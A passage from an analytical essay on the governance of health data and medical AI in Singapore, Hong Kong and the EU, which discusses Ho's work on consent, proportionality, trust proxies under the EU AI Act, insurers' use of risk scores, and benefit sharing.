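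Ho's 2026 article on medical AI in the area has the terms "regulatory rule of law" and "AI sovereignty" in its title. In Chinese policy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future*, AI sovereignty emphasises a nation's right to regulate AI by its own values and interests. The rule of law, in its ordinary sense, requires officials to act under public rules that people can know in advance and challenge. These are general meanings, not Ho's definitions, but they help explain why the area is a hard case. A state that controls its data closely may want to decide each transfer on its merits, while hospitals need to know beforehand what they may do. The standard contract tends towards predictable rules, but the state keeps some discretion through its power to class a dataset as important.

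### When the public interest replaces consent

Singapore's two Acts let researchers proceed without consent partly on the ground that the research benefits the public. One objection is that researchers can claim such a benefit for almost any medical project. A lung model might save lives, and so might a model that predicts missed appointments or one that helps an insurer find people at risk. The people who judge the claim may also work for the hospital that gains from the project.

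Proportionality is the usual legal answer, and Ho has a 2026 chapter on how the principle applies to Hong Kong's digital measures against epidemics. Li and Wan (2021), in *COVID-19 control and preventive measures*, explain that Hong Kong courts use a four-stage test for measures that restrict rights:

1. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim.
2. It must have a rational connection with that aim.
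3. It must go no further than is reasonably necessary.
4. It must strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the burden on the people whose rights it restricts.

Digital contact tracing is a good case for applying this test. Ho and his co-authors Karel Caals and Zhang discussed it in a 2020 article as one of several tools, along with thermal cameras and health chatbots, that East Asian governments introduced quickly for infection control. They considered how this experience was spreading digital technology well beyond public health, and what concerns might follow. They did not apply the test themselves.

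Hong Kong's app recorded the places a person visited and kept the record on their phone. Slowing a deadly infection is a legitimate aim, and recording visits is rationally connected to it if enough people use the app and officials act on the warnings. Necessity depends on the design, and keeping the record on the phone is less intrusive than sending everyone's movements to a central database. According to *Enforcement of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Apps* (2022), this design left users in control of their data until they tested positive, when a legal duty to disclose information limited that control. The fair balance would then depend on how long officials kept the information, what else they did with it, and how the rules treated people without a smartphone.

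Singapore's use of contact-tracing data shows how a measure's aim can expand. The government had assured people that the data were for contact tracing, but later confirmed that the police could use them in criminal investigations. In February 2021 Parliament restricted police use to serious offences such as murder and terrorism. Because solving a murder is plainly in the public interest, a "public interest" requirement alone does little to limit how data are used. A court that applied the test properly would have to treat police use as a new measure with a new aim, and start again from the first stage.

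The test has weaknesses. Judges often defer to governments on necessity, especially in an emergency, and Hong Kong's courts have made little use of the fourth stage. The test also applies only to laws and official measures, so a research team that relies on section 62 doesn't have to pass it before opening the archive.

Monash University lists Ho as an author of the World Health Organization's 2017 guidelines on ethics in public health surveillance, which set firmer limits. Under the guidelines, people may be obliged to contribute data without giving consent if surveillance needs complete data and protections are in place. Under the same guidelines, health authorities should not share identifiable data with agencies likely to act against individuals, or for uses unrelated to public health. Police use of tracing data would be hard to reconcile with that limit. The guidelines represent the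 collective views of a large group. They concern surveillance by health authorities, so they do not settle what a hospital may do with health data for a software company.

The same reasoning would still improve a review board's decision about the scans. Better detection of lung cancer is a legitimate aim, and the archive is clearly connected to it. The third stage would require the team to explain why it could not work with de-identified images on the hospital's own computers. The fourth would require the board to consider the patients who would have refused and what the hospital and the company stand to earn. A board that only had to find some public benefit could approve the project without considering either.

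## What makes data sharing and health AI trustworthy

A review board's approval to reuse old chest scans does not keep them safe afterwards. In July 2018 the *Straits Times* reported that attackers had stolen data from SingHealth, one of Singapore's three main public hospital groups. Six months later it reported that someone had leaked data from the national HIV registry online. *Who is watching the watchdog?* (Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2020) gives totals of 1.6 million patient records in the first case and more than 14,000 names in the second, though the newspaper's headline on SingHealth gave 1.5 million patients. Both incidents involved identifiable records and, although neither involved research, they gave people a reason to doubt any promise to keep data secure.

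Between May and July 2019 the same team held seven focus groups with 62 people in Singapore, who often brought up the two breaches without prompting. Participants did not expect perfect security, and were generally comfortable with universities and hospitals, at home or abroad, using de-identified data for research likely to help patients. Many said they would trust the health ministry to hold the data, although some recognised that it had been responsible for the data in the breaches. Lysaght and colleagues suggest that the government's investigations and quick reforms may have helped sustain that trust, along with a long-standing acceptance of paternalistic government.

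When discussing de-identified data, the participants kept returning to personal data, even though the facilitator had explained the difference and nearly half of them had university degrees. Singapore's two data Acts depend heavily on this distinction, but it may do little to reassure the people whose data are involved.

Commercial use was more contentious. Some participants pointed out that drug companies develop new medicines, while others worried about prices and wanted companies to return some of the benefit to Singapore. Participants were strongly reluctant to share data with insurers, although a few saw possible advantages for patients. Reluctance to let companies commercialise public datasets was also common in the international research the team reviewed. The sample was 62 volunteers recruited online, so it cannot show how common these views are, but insurers also came last in the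 later survey of 1,000 people. Several participants wanted an independent body to oversee data sharing, and one asked who would oversee that body.

### Signs that stand in for checking

Ho addresses trustworthiness most fully in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024), which analyses the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. An "epistemic environment" is, roughly, the conditions that affect what people can know and whom they have reason to believe. Singapore and Hong Kong could borrow the reasoning, but the Act's duties do not apply to their hospitals unless a system or its output reaches the European market.

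On this account, trust involves a trustor, a trustee and a matter entrusted, as when a patient trusts a hospital with her scan. This makes her vulnerable, because the hospital may fail her. Trust also involves more than reliability. Ho and Caals imagine a healthcare facility whose procedures are complete and up to date. People still distrust it because they doubt that the staff care about patients or will follow the procedures.

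People can trust an institution more or less than it deserves. To connect trust with trustworthiness, Ho and Caals adopt the philosopher J. Adam Carter's idea that trusting and responding to trust are both performances aimed at cooperation. One can judge each by whether it succeeds and whether the success comes from competence. If a hospital has never lost a scan only because nobody tried to steal one, it has not yet shown that it can protect its scans.

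Few patients could judge a hospital's security, and few doctors could audit a lung cancer model. A governance regime therefore divides the work so that developers test and document the model, assessors examine it, regulators supervise them, and the doctor looks for a mark on the product. The mark is a proxy of trustworthiness, a sign the doctor can check instead of assessing the model personally. Ho and Caals take the term from Kate Harvey and Graeme Laurie, whose examples from health research include consent, anonymisation and public engagement. On this view, consent is one of several signs that researchers take their obligations seriously, which fits the earlier argument for stewardship.

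The paper picks out four features of the Act's regime, the first of which is oversight. The European AI Office writes templates, including one for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, and supports cross-border investigations. It also helps national regulators who cannot get the information they need about a large general-purpose model.

Governance is also collaborative. A board of member states advises on how to apply the Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to possible risks, and an advisory forum includes industry, civil society and universities. Two EU agencies and three standards bodies have permanent places on the forum. Patients have no guaranteed place and would have to rely on a civil society group to represent them.

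Most of the detailed duties concern risk management, the third feature. The Act bans some uses outright, such as systems that exploit a person's age or disability and cause significant harm. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and systems that price health insurance. If the lung model fell into this class, its developer would have to:

- manage risks throughout the model's life;
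- train it on relevant and sufficiently representative data;
- record how accurate it is for particular groups of patients;
- design it so that people can oversee it.

After a conformity assessment, the model would carry the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements.

The fourth feature is the Act's support for innovation. The Act leaves room for research before a product reaches the market and divides supervision so that regulators do not duplicate each other's work. Ho and Caals also warn that if transparency rules make experts justify everything to the public, the experts may oversimplify or avoid good decisions that are hard to explain.

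Much of this regime has yet to take effect. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk deadlines to August 2028. The later date would probably apply to a model inside a medical device. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) says the delay solves little and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. For Ho and Caals's argument, the delay means nobody can yet observe whether the Act's high-risk requirements produce signs that doctors and patients can rely on.

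### Testing before there is a mark

Because a mark does not help with a system that is still experimental, the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests a new system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The developer and regulator agree on a plan that sets out the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. A developer who follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for harm to others. Regulators also learn from the tests and may change their requirements.

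Within a sandbox, a developer may reuse personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose. The chest scans are an obvious candidate. The main conditions, as Ho and Caals set them out, are:

- the project serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting or treating disease;
- anonymised or synthetic data would not meet the need;
- the developer watches for high risks to the people concerned and can stop the work;
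- the data stay in an isolated environment, open only to authorised staff;
- the processing leads to no decisions that affect those people;
- the developer deletes the data when the project or the retention period ends.

The developer must also keep logs, and the authorities publish a short summary of the project. Singapore's research exception has two similar conditions, but the European list, which does not include the patient's consent, adds much more about what happens once the developer has the data.

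Consent matters more in real-world testing, where a developer tries a high-risk system on people in ordinary conditions, outside a sandbox. In health, Ho and Caals give the examples of systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare and systems that price health insurance. Participants must be told what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. They may refuse to take part, or withdraw later without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The developer must report serious incidents and act on them at once.

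Ho and Caals also write that consent can be waived if asking for it would prevent the test and the test would not harm the person. Article 60 of the Act appears to limit this waiver to law enforcement, in which case a hospital or insurer could not use it.

Ho and Caals call the trust these settings need "participatory". Since no settled proxy exists, the people involved have to negotiate what the developer may do, what counts as good conduct and how to adjust the terms as they learn. This is a sensible description of real-world testing, where a person can refuse or leave, but it fits the sandbox less well. The developer and the regulator agree on the plan, and the regulator may bring in ethicists or civil society groups, but nobody has to tell the patients whose scans are used. A sandbox for the lung model would be participatory for those patients only if the regulator chose to involve them.

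### Is an acceptable risk enough?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, accuse the European Commission of conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and only about AI in public institutions, but many hospitals are public institutions. Their case runs roughly as follows:

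1. An institution shows that it is trustworthy over time, through repeated checks, communication and accountability.
2. The proposal instead has experts decide, before a system goes on sale, whether its remaining risks are acceptable.
3. Developers of many high-risk systems may make that judgement themselves. Others choose and pay an outside assessor, who has a financial reason to keep them happy.
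4. The people about whom the system makes decisions have no defined role.
5. An official label of trustworthiness may therefore raise trust that the system has not earned, or fail to raise trust that it has.

They add that such trust is easy to manipulate. Assuring people that a human is involved in a decision may make them trust it more, even if that human has almost no influence on the outcome.

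Laux and colleagues searched two research databases for work on trust in public-sector AI and found 541 papers. Seventy-one were relevant, and nine of those were empirical studies that met all their criteria. None of the nine had participants from the European Union, and none examined whether informed consent affects trust. The evidence was therefore too limited to say confidently whether the Act would create trust.

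Ho and Caals reply briefly that the Act uses risk to align AI systems with regulation, because systems with different risks need different proxies. They do not read it as equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They also say that the Act tries to create an environment for trust rather than engineer trust itself. They explicitly leave aside the wider relationship between trust and risk.

This reply answers the charge of confusion, because a regulator can use risk to decide how closely to examine a system without believing that low risk is all there is to trust. The account also partly allows for conduct over time, since the Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. But the reply does not answer the more serious objection, about who makes the judgement and who pays for it. That objection is more serious because the proxy's reliability depends on the process used to produce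 it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 medical models are sound. If an assessor passes all the sound models and 10 of the 20 unsound ones, 90 models get the mark, and each has an 89% chance of being sound. If the assessor wants repeat business and so passes 18 of the 20 unsound models, the chance falls to 82%, only slightly above the 80% a doctor would assume for a model they knew nothing about. The doctor can't tell from the mark how lenient the assessor was.

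Ho (2023) notes in *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* that people often take the CE mark on medical devices as a sign of quality, although it shows only that a device conforms to the rules. He also notes that the bodies that certify higher-risk devices are private companies that charge a fee. Ho and Caals say that regulators supervise certification. The mark's value therefore depends on how independent those regulators are and how often they check, which was the worry in the Singapore focus groups.

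### When an insurer uses the data

Health insurance is a clear example of how data can be used against the people who supplied them. If the lung model can detect slight damage years before any symptoms, an insurer could charge a patient more because of the same finding that lets her doctor treat her early.

Ho, Ali and Caals (2020), in *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics*, explain that insurers use risk scores to predict whether a person's claims, relative to the premiums paid, will cost more or less than average. More detailed scores can help an insurer to plan, but they can also split customers into smaller groups and penalise people who are already vulnerable. The paper cites a widely used American algorithm under which Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. It also reports that, when it was written, there was no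 evidence that more detailed scoring had excluded high-risk people from insurance, so the harm to vulnerable people was partly a prediction.

Consent and de-identification give little protection here. Once a developer has trained the model, an insurer could apply it to any scan it can obtain, even if the person scanned had refused to let researchers use it. The harm comes from what the insurer does with the model, so rules on collecting the training data cannot prevent it. Ho and colleagues ask whether control over personal information is enough to sustain trust, and propose four further measures.

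Ho and colleagues' first condition for trustworthy data sharing and health AI is a clear framework for data governance. They treat European data protection law as a minimum. That law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People must also have a simple way to challenge the result. Ho and colleagues conclude that an insurer could not reject a claim based on an algorithm's output alone. That seems too strong, because an insurer could ask for explicit consent when a customer signs up.

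Their second measure is a set of transparent rules about which information insurers may use. The American Affordable Care Act, for example, lets insurers use only five factors to set premiums, including age, location and tobacco use, so they cannot use the results of a lung scan. Such a rule protects people whether or not they read a consent form, including those who never shared any data. It still needs supervision because a permitted factor such as location may correlate with race.

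Third, people should help decide how insurers may combine and use data about them. Ho and colleagues connect this with insurance plans that charge patients less for treatments of high clinical value, such as medicines for diabetes or blood pressure, so that customers would benefit from the analysis of their data. The paper does not specify how people would take part, and it would matter a great deal whether they could veto a use or only comment on it.

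Finally, insurers and regulators should work together to make the analysis accurate and transparent. Regulators need insurers' technical knowledge, but close cooperation risks making them lenient, just as depending on repeat business can make an assessor lenient. The paper's warning that market forces alone cannot protect the public is a reason to give regulators enough expertise to disagree with insurers.

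### What patients should get back

Preventing harm does not settle what patients should gain if the lung model succeeds. Ho (2022), in *Operationalizing “One Health” as “One Digital Health” Through a Global Framework*, approaches this question through international rules on sharing biological material. "One Health" is the idea that the health of people, animals and ecosystems is connected, and "One Digital Health" applies digital technology to all three.

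Ho starts from the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol. Under these agreements, a country can require researchers to obtain permission before using its plants, animals or microbes, and to share the benefits. In 2006, Indonesia relied on the Convention when it refused to share samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus without an assurance of benefits in return. After years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted a framework in 2011 for sharing pandemic influenza viruses and the benefits of research on them, such as vaccines.

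The Convention does not cover human genetic material. Ho proposes a broader framework that would cover human and non-human material, and the data researchers derive from it. It would make fair benefit sharing an explicit principle and replace separate deals between countries with common arrangements. The benefits could include money, joint ownership of patents, affordable treatment or help in building local research capacity.

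He also favours federated data systems, in which each hospital keeps its own records and software lets authorised researchers use them under agreed rules without moving the datasets. For the lung project, hospitals in several places could contribute scans without creating a single archive that attackers could steal. The system would also record where the data came from, making it easier to work out who should share in the benefits.

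Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, opposes restrictions on access to genetic sequence data. It argues that free access is already a benefit, since more than half the users of the main open databases are said to come from poorer countries, and that permits and fees obstruct research. Ho answers that people and countries share more when they trust the terms. His best example is GISAID, a database of virus sequences that requires users to identify themselves and to credit the laboratories that supplied the data. It assembled the most comprehensive collection of sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19. But Ho acknowledges that some researchers thought its limits on redistributing data had slowed their work.

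Extending these rules to patients makes it unclear who gives permission. Under the Nagoya Protocol, "prior informed consent" means the consent of a national authority. A government could agree to share scans on good terms and keep the proceeds, while the patients got nothing and had no say. Ho generally requires individual consent for human data. He adds that consent gives people control but not ownership, so they have no general right to sell their data, and that society expects them to contribute for the common good. His framework therefore points towards shared returns without promising payments to individual patients. Some of the Singapore focus group participants wanted something similar from companies.

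Ho's 2023 paper gives a different reason for sharing benefits, which is that everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The United Nations committee that oversees the Covenant says states must, among other things, ensure access to the applications of science that are critical to health, direct public research money to the greatest needs, and let people take part in making national policy.

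Ho applies this right to medical devices that continue to learn after they go on sale. His main example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that American regulators authorised in 2018 with its ability to learn switched off. The risk assessment a device passed could stop being accurate as the device changes with use, so he wants patients and doctors to help regulators monitor it. He does not discuss what people should receive for supplying data. Molnár-Gábor (2024), in *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health-related data*, comes closer to that question by applying the same right to the processing of health data.

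The two arguments lead to different ways of sharing the benefits of the lung model. If patients deserve a return because they supplied the scans, the hospital could ask for cheap access for its own patients. The right to science belongs to everyone, including people who refused to take part and people in countries that supplied no data, so it would count against a deal that made the model affordable in only one place. The right is also hard to enforce, because states need only do what their resources allow. Singapore is not a party to the Covenant, although the Covenant applies in Hong Kong and mainland China. A Singapore hospital could protect its patients more directly by writing an affordable price into its contract with the developer before releasing any scans.
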